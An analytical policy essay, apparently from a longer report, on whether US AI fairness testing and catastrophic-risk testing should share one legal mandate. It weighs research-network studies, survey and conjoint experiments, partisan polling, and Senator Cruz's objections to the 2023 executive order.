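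The catastrophic-risk community also helped broaden the meaning of "AI safety". David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK institute, recalls in *Alignment and safety part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. He thinks they did so to gain respectability, by including problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. When the broad meaning caught on, some of them popularised "AI existential safety" as a term for the narrower one.

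Yudkowsky's request for two names is compatible with one statute that creates two programmes and names them separately. Albergotti went further and opposed combining the issues in one agency. He asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects US workers from physical harm, also handling workplace discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argued that no single agency has the capacity for all that, and that combining the issues would expose them all to toxic politics.

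Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have already conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss other concerns, including extinction. He is well placed to know, but he belongs to one side. Those opponents also had other reasons to resist regulation, so a narrower vocabulary might have offered little protection.

### Who writes papers with whom

The quarrels involve a few dozen prominent people. To find out whether ordinary researchers are similarly divided, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 "safety" or 102 "ethics" keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They built a network that links two authors if they wrote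 a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. With two camps of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 percent. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7 percent.

Links between the camps also depended on few people. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. Their abstract gives a similar figure for papers, with 5 percent of papers accounting for more than 85 percent of bridging connections.

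That second finding mostly reflects how much scientific collaboration depends on hubs in general. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains, less than two percentage points below the share with the real labels. Another of their measures shows a modest gap. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors could do so, which means an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

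The 83.1 percent figure also has a problem, starting with the keywords used to classify papers. A paper's score is its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total matches. If an audit of a hiring tool matches only "gender bias", an ethics keyword, it counts as pure ethics. If it also says the tool lacks "explainability", a safety keyword, it becomes "mixed". The safety list also includes everyday words such as "testing" and "validation". In a trial on unrelated papers, the safety keywords wrongly accepted 41 percent and the ethics keywords 56 percent. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which camp each remaining paper belonged to.

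By this method, 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed, yet the published percentages seem to have no separate category for them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within their own camp. Of all links, 16.9 percent cross the divide. Together, these figures imply that 46.9 percent of links are between safety authors and 36.2 percent are between ethics authors. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so the count either left out links to mixed authors or assigned each mixed author to a camp. If it left out those links, it excluded the people most likely to work across the divide, and the communities are less separate than the 83.1 percent of links within camps suggests.

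The samples also don't quite match the two communities that would lobby over a testing mandate. "Safety" here includes much technical work on making models reliable, by researchers who may have no view on catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where catastrophic-risk researchers publish a lot of their work.

### How often papers discuss the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what researchers in the two fields write about each other. Their sample of 3,555 papers, including preprints, has 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two measures. "Engagement" is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration"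 is how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or more counts as high.

Papers with two low scores are classified as disengagement, and 95.4 percent of papers fall into this category. The remaining 163 divide as follows.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence (high integration, low engagement) | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Bridging (both high) | 21 | 38 | 59 |
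| Confrontation (high engagement, low integration) | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Confrontation is the rarest of these and comes mostly from the ethics side. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite authors who argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them. Still, 26 papers out of more than 1,700 is a small number on which to judge a community.

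Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. Someone who writes about the internal circuits of a language model has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The scoring also counts a paper as disengaged if it mentions the other field only in passing. Since 25 percent of ethics papers and 40 percent of safety papers mention the other field somewhere, a looser definition would have made the fields look much less divided.

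Sorting papers with a language model introduces its own errors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if it persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model was. The check also covered only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers the model had first called disengaged. One mistake in that sample would imply about 34 in the full set, which is large compared with 163.

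In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's closer reading of the 163 papers, about three-quarters, in both fields, deal with whether AI evaluations establish what their authors claim. According to one ethics paper, many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. According to one safety paper, a technique for detecting truthfulness may instead be detecting the word "not". The two communities could build a shared evaluation platform around this concern. They could also test how safeguards interact, since methods for reducing toxic output can, according to another paper in the set, bias a model against marginalised groups. Technical robustness offers less common ground, as a fifth of the disengaged papers work on it and none of the bridging papers do.

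### From papers to alliances

People who never write a paper together may still lobby together, since signing a joint letter to a committee takes little time. A sociologist and a reinforcement learning specialist have different methods, journals and funders, so they would rarely write papers together even if they agreed about everything. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

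A testing coalition also includes civil rights lawyers, trade unions, company lobbyists and congressional staff, who do not publish at machine learning conferences. It might need only a dozen trusted organisers, though it would suffer if two or three of them left.

The evidence may also understate hostility. DAIR replied to the pause letter in a website statement rather than a paper, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their papers may miss arguments on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where many catastrophic-risk researchers write. A co-authorship network cannot show a fight over jobs such as the one at NIST in 2024. Lobbying records would be better evidence because they show which organisations endorsed the same bill, opposed each other's bills, or stayed out.

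### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

The most developed proposal for cooperation assumes that the disagreement will last. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which parties support the same policy for different reasons without settling their dispute. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI, they point to years of joint work on military uses by activists, lawyers and institutions with both near-term and long-term concerns, including the Future of Life Institute.

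Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. They think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development by quarrelling publicly in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their point, so the cases don't show how often united experts fail.

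Both communities could support one part of a joint testing mandate, the power to make developers open their systems to outside scrutiny. The pause letter's signatories endorsed independent review of advanced systems before training, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Gebru and colleagues, who attacked the letter, wanted the law to require developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Both groups wanted to end companies' self-policing, and each could have supported that without accepting the other's view of the future.

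The rest of a bundled mandate is harder to describe in this way. Fairness campaigners want fairness tests and catastrophic-risk campaigners want biosecurity tests, so putting both in one law is a trade, or logroll. When money is tight, each partner in a trade would be tempted to keep its own programme and drop the other's, as in the voting model. Supporters of a common power to inspect models would still want it even if the other side withdrew.

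Even where the two communities agree, their agreement could break down. Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. If a developer offered early access to its next model on condition that the results stay secret, catastrophic-risk testers might accept, since they would keep many of their findings secret anyway. The offer would defeat the purpose for fairness campaigners, who wanted access so that the public could see the results.

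Stix and Maas also warn against vague wording. Campaigners could all endorse "safe and responsible AI", but their argument over what "safety" covers would then resume inside the agency. They recommend tying the agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. For a testing body, that would mean a statute that lists both kinds of test and funds each separately.

They also describe such agreements as stopgaps, whereas a statute creates an institution that may last for decades. A review after five years would give the two communities an occasion to reopen the questions they had set aside, but opponents would also know when to try to split them.

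## What survey experiments show about framing and packaging

Fairness groups and catastrophic-risk groups will find it easier to lobby together if voters can worry about both kinds of harm at once. Survey experiments can test whether voters do, by randomly assigning a large number of people to read different texts and comparing their answers. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in answers almost certainly comes from the text.

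### Does talk of extinction lower concern about present harms?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim on 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone.

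Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Across the three rounds, participants rated how capable AI is of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms are in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If attention were a fixed quantity, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

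The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the May round, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correcting for the number of tests, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, with a cut-off of 0.05). The larger June round found an increase of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A real effect should have reappeared in June, unless it exists only among British readers, who were included only in May.

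Participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing worries. This gives sponsors of a testing body a reason to include fairness, which would tie a programme about remote-seeming dangers to dangers that people already believe in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to home. But their examples are lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health problems, which nearly any voter can imagine happening in their own family, whereas discrimination by an algorithm feels close only to some voters.

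*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### Adding social policies to a climate package

Climate campaigners faced the bundling question earlier. The Green New Deal, a set of proposals from US Democrats, combined emissions cuts with reforms of health care, wages and housing. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested whether this kind of bundling affects public support, using a representative sample of 2,476 Americans in summer 2019. Each person saw three pairs of climate packages and chose one from each pair. A computer assembled the packages at random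 from six elements: a social programme, an economic programme, a carbon tax, a rise in household energy bills, a level of government spending and the parties of the sponsors.

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because every ingredient varies independently of the others, they can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people pick a package containing it. (A respondent sees six packages, so the estimates draw on 14,856 of them.)

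| Ingredient | Effect on all respondents, in percentage points | Effect on Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |
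| Energy bills up by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Fell, much as for Democrats |

Each of the seven social and economic programmes made the climate package more popular overall, but two of them attracted Democrats while driving Republicans away. A fairness clause could affect support as affordable housing did or as government health insurance did, and the experiment doesn't show which. The clause would at least avoid the largest loss of support in the table, because fairness testing wouldn't raise anyone's monthly bills.

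These results may not carry over to legislation, because respondents had to choose one of two climate packages and could not reject both. A provision that helps one package beat another may not persuade anyone to prefer a climate law to no law, which is the choice legislators usually face.

Conjoint averages also give extra weight to people who care intensely, so they are a poor substitute for a count of votes. Suppose 100 people each compare a package that includes free college with one that does not. Forty care so much about college that they always pick the package that includes it. The other sixty slightly prefer to leave it out, but other differences between the packages often sway them, so they still pick the package with free college 45 percent of the time. That package then wins 40 + 27 = 67 of the 100 choices, although sixty people would prefer the same package without free college.

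### Changing the reason for a policy

A 2021 experiment by Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla seems to point the other way. History News Network's *Does Racial Justice Depend on Avoiding White Backlash?* recounts that the two became interested when Democratic politicians began promoting economic programmes by stressing their benefits for racial equality, since earlier work had found that such arguments lose support. English and Kalla took their arguments from the politicians' own rhetoric and tested six policies, which Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists as a $15 minimum wage, forgiveness of $50,000 in student debt, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform. Respondents read a case for a policy based on economic class, race or both, and rated their support on a seven-point scale.

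The class argument raised the share of supporters by 2.1 percentage points. The racial and combined arguments had no detectable effect on that share, according to a passage of the paper that the political blog Jabberwocking quotes in *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?* Black respondents found the racial arguments more convincing than white or Hispanic respondents did, but even they found the class arguments more convincing.

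Readers disagreed about how much racial framing hurts support for a policy. UCLA Luskin's *Gilens on Debate Over How to Frame Progressive Policies* quotes English and Kalla's own conclusion that "linking public policies to race is detrimental for support of those policies". Slow Boring called the racial arguments mildly counterproductive, and Jabberwocking thought they did no harm. The share of supporters fits Jabberwocking's reading best, since the class argument raised it slightly and the racial argument did not detectably lower it.

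### Why the two results differ

Bergquist and her co-authors changed what a package contained, while English and Kalla changed only the reason given for each policy. A low-paid worker gains the same money from a $15 minimum wage whatever politicians say about it, so a new reason offers people less than a new benefit does. The effects also look further apart than they are. An 11-point gain in a forced choice between two packages and a 2-point gain in the share of people who support a policy are measured on different scales, so they don't show that one approach works five times as well as the other.

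Fairness testing falls between the two. It is an actual programme, like affordable housing, but it protects people from losses that most would never notice, such as software wrongly rejecting their job application. Mentioning it also suggests a reason for the policy, so some voters who hear that a new agency will test AI for racial bias will assume that the whole agency, including its biosecurity tests, exists to promote racial equality.

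How sponsors describe the programme may therefore matter. They could present it as a check that hiring and lending software obeys the law, which covers older and disabled applicants as well as racial minorities. English and Kalla's result gives a weak reason to expect this to be better received than an appeal to racial equality alone. It gives no reason to hide the programme, because their experiment concerned policies that are not explicitly about race. The same Slow Boring article also recommended more money for government tests that detect illegal discrimination, which are similar to an audit of a hiring model. By that argument, it would be a mistake to promote tests for bioweapons as a form of racial justice.

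### Experiments and polls on AI rules

The closest experiment on AI itself is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study in seven countries. Respondents chose between sets of rules that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or private authority, and national or international control. On average, they preferred rules that favoured safety, government authority and international control for AI in workplaces, policing and the military. The preference for international control was modest for workplaces and policing and stronger for military AI.

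Workplace and police AI systems raise mostly fairness questions, while military systems come closer to catastrophic risk. The public in the seven countries surveyed wanted government to put safety first in all three areas, which favors a combined mandate. Their differing views on international rules slightly favor separate mandates, since a single national body might satisfy people's wishes about hiring software better than their wishes about weapons. Political ideology did not predict support for regulation, but pooling the results across countries could hide a party divide in any one of them.

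In the United States, pollsters have varied the wording of proposals more than experimenters have. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. The survey presented federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing. Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans when the alternative to safety review was a focus on AI opportunity, and also when the question compared safety review with the review of new drugs. Since the same people answered every question, the differences reflect the content of the proposals as well as their wording.

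One pair of questions in the survey resembles a test of bundling. When voters chose between a local ban on data centres and data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban dropped to 38 percent when the data centres came with a package of safety and security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. So voters accepted a mixture of catastrophic-risk and social protections without obvious objection. But the package didn't cover discrimination, and the pollsters didn't test a version with only some of the parts, so the 19-point change could have come from any of them.

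Child safety might be easier to combine with catastrophic-risk testing than fairness would be. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported opposition across parties to a ten-year ban on state AI safety laws. The poll is evidence of broad support for AI rules, but weaker evidence about whether citing child safety would win votes for a testing body.

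### Opinion by party

Question wording explains a good deal of what polls find, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives its wording in full. One question described national-security testing, in which government experts would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Respondents read an argument for testing and an argument that it could give government too much influence over private companies and slow development. After reading both, 59 percent supported testing, 23 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure. Another question, which included no opposing argument, asked whether respondents agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it, and 84 percent agreed. The 59 percent figure is probably the better guide to how a public argument would go.

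Other pollsters asked different questions. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked about a White House proposal to vet models before release (*By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*AI Topline*, 2026). The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* covers a 2025 poll on whether AI will threaten the future of humanity.

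There is much less polling on fairness testing. In the closest survey, about AI that makes decisions, the University of Maryland asked whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they trained such systems, to help with testing and audits. Respondents considered arguments for and against before they answered.

| Statement or proposal | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
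|---|---|---|---|
| Government should test advanced models for national-security risks | 56 | 65 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | 72 | 72 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 87 | 82 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| The White House should vet models before release | 79 (Harris voters) | 90 (Trump voters) | Institute for Family Studies, 2026 |
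| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60 | 53 | Cobb County Courier, 2025 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 |
| Companies must disclose how they trained decision-making AI | 76 | 77 | University of Maryland |

Majorities of both parties' voters support catastrophic-risk testing on its own, so in the voting model sponsors have little reason to add a fairness clause. But legislators evidently don't simply follow the polls, since the US institute had worked for more than two years without a statute when the June survey took place. If they did, the survey result would be a fairly strong argument for a separate mandate. Too few legislators were willing to act, and a fairness clause might still win some over.

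In the last row of the table, Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers about disclosing training data, which complicates the common assumption that Republican voters reject anything like a fairness audit. The question doesn't ask about fairness testing directly, though, and a respondent could want training data disclosed for privacy or security reasons.

### The missing experiment

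No published experiment appears to have directly tested a package that combines fairness and catastrophic-risk testing. To do so, researchers could randomly assign respondents to one of four proposals: a body that tests only for catastrophic risks, one that tests only for fairness, one that does both, or two that divide the work. They would ask each person whether they prefer the proposal to no new law, then show everyone the same biosecurity warning from the body responsible and ask whether they believe it. Half of each group would first read a party leader's attack on the fairness tests.

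One reason nobody has done this may be the number of participants it would take. The usual formula for the size of each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*², where *p* is the level of support and *d* is the difference the researchers hope to detect. (The two constants give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference.) With support near 60 percent and a difference of 5 points, each group needs about 1,500 people. Testing four proposals, each with and without the attack, takes eight groups, and separate results for Democrats and Republicans double the total to about 24,000 people. Detecting a difference of 2 points, roughly the size of the class effect that English and Kalla found, would take about 9,400 people per group. A poll of 1,000 voters could detect only a very large effect.

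### From survey answers to votes

Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave out bargaining, because survey respondents judge a package alone and in private, while a senator can back a fairness clause in return for something else. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, whereas a Republican legislator who votes for a bundled bill may face a primary opponent who attacks it mainly for its fairness clause.

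Strength of feeling also matters, but most polls measure it badly. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is an exception. Of 1,690 adults surveyed in June, 55 percent strongly supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 3 percent strongly opposed it. So little strong opposition suggests that voters would not punish a legislator for supporting tests. But the demand for publication is a problem for catastrophic-risk testers, who keep many results secret for good reason. A fairness programme with public audits would come closer to the openness these respondents wanted.

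Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines and answered questions immediately afterward. In a campaign over a bill, people hear repeated messages and opponents' replies for months. The small effects in these experiments could fade within days or build up with repetition, and we can't tell which from a single exposure. The climate and racial-framing experiments also covered subjects that most Americans had heard the parties argue about for years. Many people are still undecided about AI, so an attack on one half of a mandate might change their views more.

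Changes in opinion since 2025 show how quickly party lines on AI can move. Around President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, when the US institute was still a Biden creation, 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans supported authorising it in law, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. When the same pollster asked about authorising the federal testing office in June 2026, 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans were in favour. The institute's move to a Republican administration may explain the rise in Republican support, but AI had also become more capable and more worrying, and the two samples differed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a partisan reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. The Institute for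 Family Studies result fits the same pattern, with Trump voters more enthusiastic than Harris voters about vetting by Trump's White House.

If voters' trust in a testing body depends partly on who is president, current support for catastrophic-risk testing is weak evidence of how a bundled body would fare after the next change of government. Gallup found that 72 percent of people want independent experts to test AI before release, compared with 48 percent who want the government to do it and 37 percent who want each company to. A shared laboratory run by outside scientists might therefore keep the public's trust better than an office inside a government department.

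Who sponsors a bill may matter as much as what it contains. Bergquist and her co-authors found that people preferred a climate package with sponsors from both parties to one with only Democratic sponsors, and that Republican respondents accounted for the whole difference. Neither party yet has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an April poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51 percent said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said the Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error.

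## What opponents of the joint mandate said they opposed

Voters had no settled view of which party would handle AI better, but Republican politicians clearly opposed President Biden's AI policy in 2024. His executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States has come to a joint mandate. One part required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and required NIST to write testing standards. Another part directed agencies to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Opponents could have attacked either part without attacking the other.

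In its July platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the whole order, which it said held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers, and to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence passage appears in a chapter on the economy and doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It left unclear whether a Republican government would keep any of the safety testing.

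### Four objections

Most of the longer documents come from Ted Cruz of Texas, who was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 and became its chairman in 2025. The committee oversees NIST, so his opinion mattered more to the US institute than most senators' did. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee wrote the other main document, a December 2024 report on AI and censorship called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Cruz and the House staff objected to fairness work, government efforts against misinformation, regulation that favours large companies, and sometimes the claims about catastrophic risk.

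| Document | Fairness work | Misinformation and speech | Regulation and capture | Catastrophic-risk claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican platform, July 2024 | "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Implied by "Free Speech" | Order hinders innovation | Not mentioned |
| Cruz on outside-funded officials, mid-2024 | "Algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase | Fear of censored algorithms | Main objection | Not disputed |
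| Cruz's committee speech, July 2024 | Mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing | Main objection | "All theoretical" |
| Cruz to RAND, September 2024 | Only the word "woke" | Main objection | Ties to AI companies | Harms called amorphous |
| Cruz on a British research centre, late 2024 | "Inequality" as a pretext | European censorship | Main objection | "Risks" in quotation marks |
| House Judiciary staff, December 2024 | Bias rules as a route to censorship | Main objection | Leverage over companies | Not a main theme |
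| Cruz to the Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Main objection | "Policing speech" | Costs to business | Not disputed |

Regulation appears in every row, usually with a charge of regulatory capture. In mid-2024 Cruz wrote to four agencies about a programme that lets universities and non-profit groups lend staff to the government and pay their salaries. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he objected that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used the programme to place associates in a White House office working on algorithmic discrimination, and that the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz was paying for AI staff at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Moskovitz is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement to which many catastrophic-risk advocates belong. Cruz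 made the same complaint about both men, so separating the two mandates would not have removed his objection.

He made the argument most fully in a July 2024 committee speech, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products, and that their companies then place former employees in government to write rules that protect the companies from smaller competitors. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" because nobody had seen such damage from AI. He also mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would save the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and the annihilation of the human race.

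That list treats fairness testing and catastrophic-risk testing as parts of the same problem, so a senator who agreed with it would have opposed a narrow bill too. In the voting model, such a member votes no with or without the fairness clause. But Cruz accepted that Congress could act against cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and he was promoting a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people. He wanted narrow AI laws that were "incremental and targeted".

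Cruz acted on the fairness objection separately. At the same session, the committee added his amendment to a bill that would have given the US institute a statutory basis. Transformer reported that the amendment would have barred federal agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess their systems for disparate impact. Cruz also told the committee, according to MeriTalk, that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" in the hands of the president's political staff and the big technology companies. His amendment did not address that complaint or his doubts that the dangers were real.

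Those doubts may have softened. At two conferences in 2025 he discussed both speeding up AI and managing its risks, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *'We Must Do Both'* took its title from his remarks. But his example of managing risk was again the law against fake explicit images. The evidence had also changed. A trial with a 2025 model found substantial uplift in biology, though someone who insists on seeing actual damage could still call that theoretical.

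### How "woke" spread to safety work

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to RAND, a research organisation that had helped the White House draft the 2023 order. His letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, focuses on section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. Cruz complained that these reports would describe how well a model "conforms with NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards". He was therefore applying "woke" to the half of the order closest to catastrophic-risk testing, without mentioning discrimination in his argument.

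Cruz argued that the Biden administration had used vague talk of harm to censor social media and was about to do the same with AI. As evidence he quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had given misinformation as an example of an existential threat at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. He also quoted her definition of AI risks, which ranged from threats to "humanity as a whole" to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Harris was trying to broaden the idea of AI safety, much as fairness advocates wanted, and her definition let Cruz argue that a rule about dangerous models was a rule about speech.

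This is good evidence that a broad definition of safety gives opponents a way to attack all of it. But the vulnerable part was misinformation, and a body could test hiring tools for discrimination without judging whether political claims are true. The letter also contains a criticism of RAND's ties that a narrow mandate would not have prevented. RAND's president was a trustee of a body that oversees Anthropic, one of its researchers had sat on OpenAI's board, and RAND had received $16 million for AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz.

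The British Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced systems, had a similar experience in late 2024, when Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether it should have registered as a foreign agent. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reproduces at length, he wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing the fact that it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Yet the activities he listed were mostly catastrophic-risk work, including a conference with the UK institute on companies' safety frameworks and advice to NIST on the misuse of powerful models. If the centre had left unemployment and inequality off its list of risks, he could not have cited them. But he was clearly looking for something to use, and he could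 still have pointed to the centre's foreign staff and lobbying.

Changing a project's wording afterwards can make opponents more suspicious. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, announced in February 2024 that it had won federal grants to advance Biden's order. After President Trump cancelled the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the group changed the announcement's title to refer to privacy technologies. Cruz called the edit Orwellian, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, and treated it as a sign that the group had something to hide. He also pointed out that the group had joined the broad consortium attached to the US institute, which he said had asked members to promote AI "fairness". Through that membership, he connected a privacy group and a testing body to the argument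 about race and sex.

### The strongest case against fairness testing

Apart from the insults, opponents made two serious arguments. The first is that disparate-impact tests embed a contested idea of fairness. The hiring model described earlier picked 60 of 200 applicants from Group A and 40 of 200 from Group B. If the employer has only 100 interviews to offer, the smallest change that satisfies the four-fifths rule is to interview 55 people from Group A and 45 from Group B, because 45/55 is 0.82 while 44/56 is 0.79. Five people in Group A then lose interviews to five people in Group B. If the model ranked everyone by the same criteria, a critic can fairly say that the tester has preferred equal results between groups to equal treatment of individuals. Arithmetic can't settle which of those is fair, so a government tester who reports a "failure" has taken a side in a political dispute, even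 if nobody in the laboratory meant to.

Civil rights lawyers reply that the rule doesn't order anyone to swap five people. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so an employer whose screen fails has to justify it or find a better one. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. On this view, a low ratio is a reason to look at a screen more closely. A model trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the prejudice in them even if no one intends to discriminate, and a test for intent alone would miss it. Declining to measure the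 gap is also a value judgment, since it leaves the losses with the people who already bear them.

The reply is strong for a hiring tool, where an employer can check predictions against performance, but weaker for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, because nobody can say what job it is supposed to predict success in.

The other argument concerns free speech. Judging a chatbot's essay about immigration or policing to be biased comes close to judging its opinion wrong. The House Judiciary staff built their report on this point, arguing that the Biden administration had pressed developers to filter models' output in the name of combating bias and misinformation. They cited evidence from Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech*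 (2024) records his warning that regulating AI could damage free speech and the creation of knowledge.

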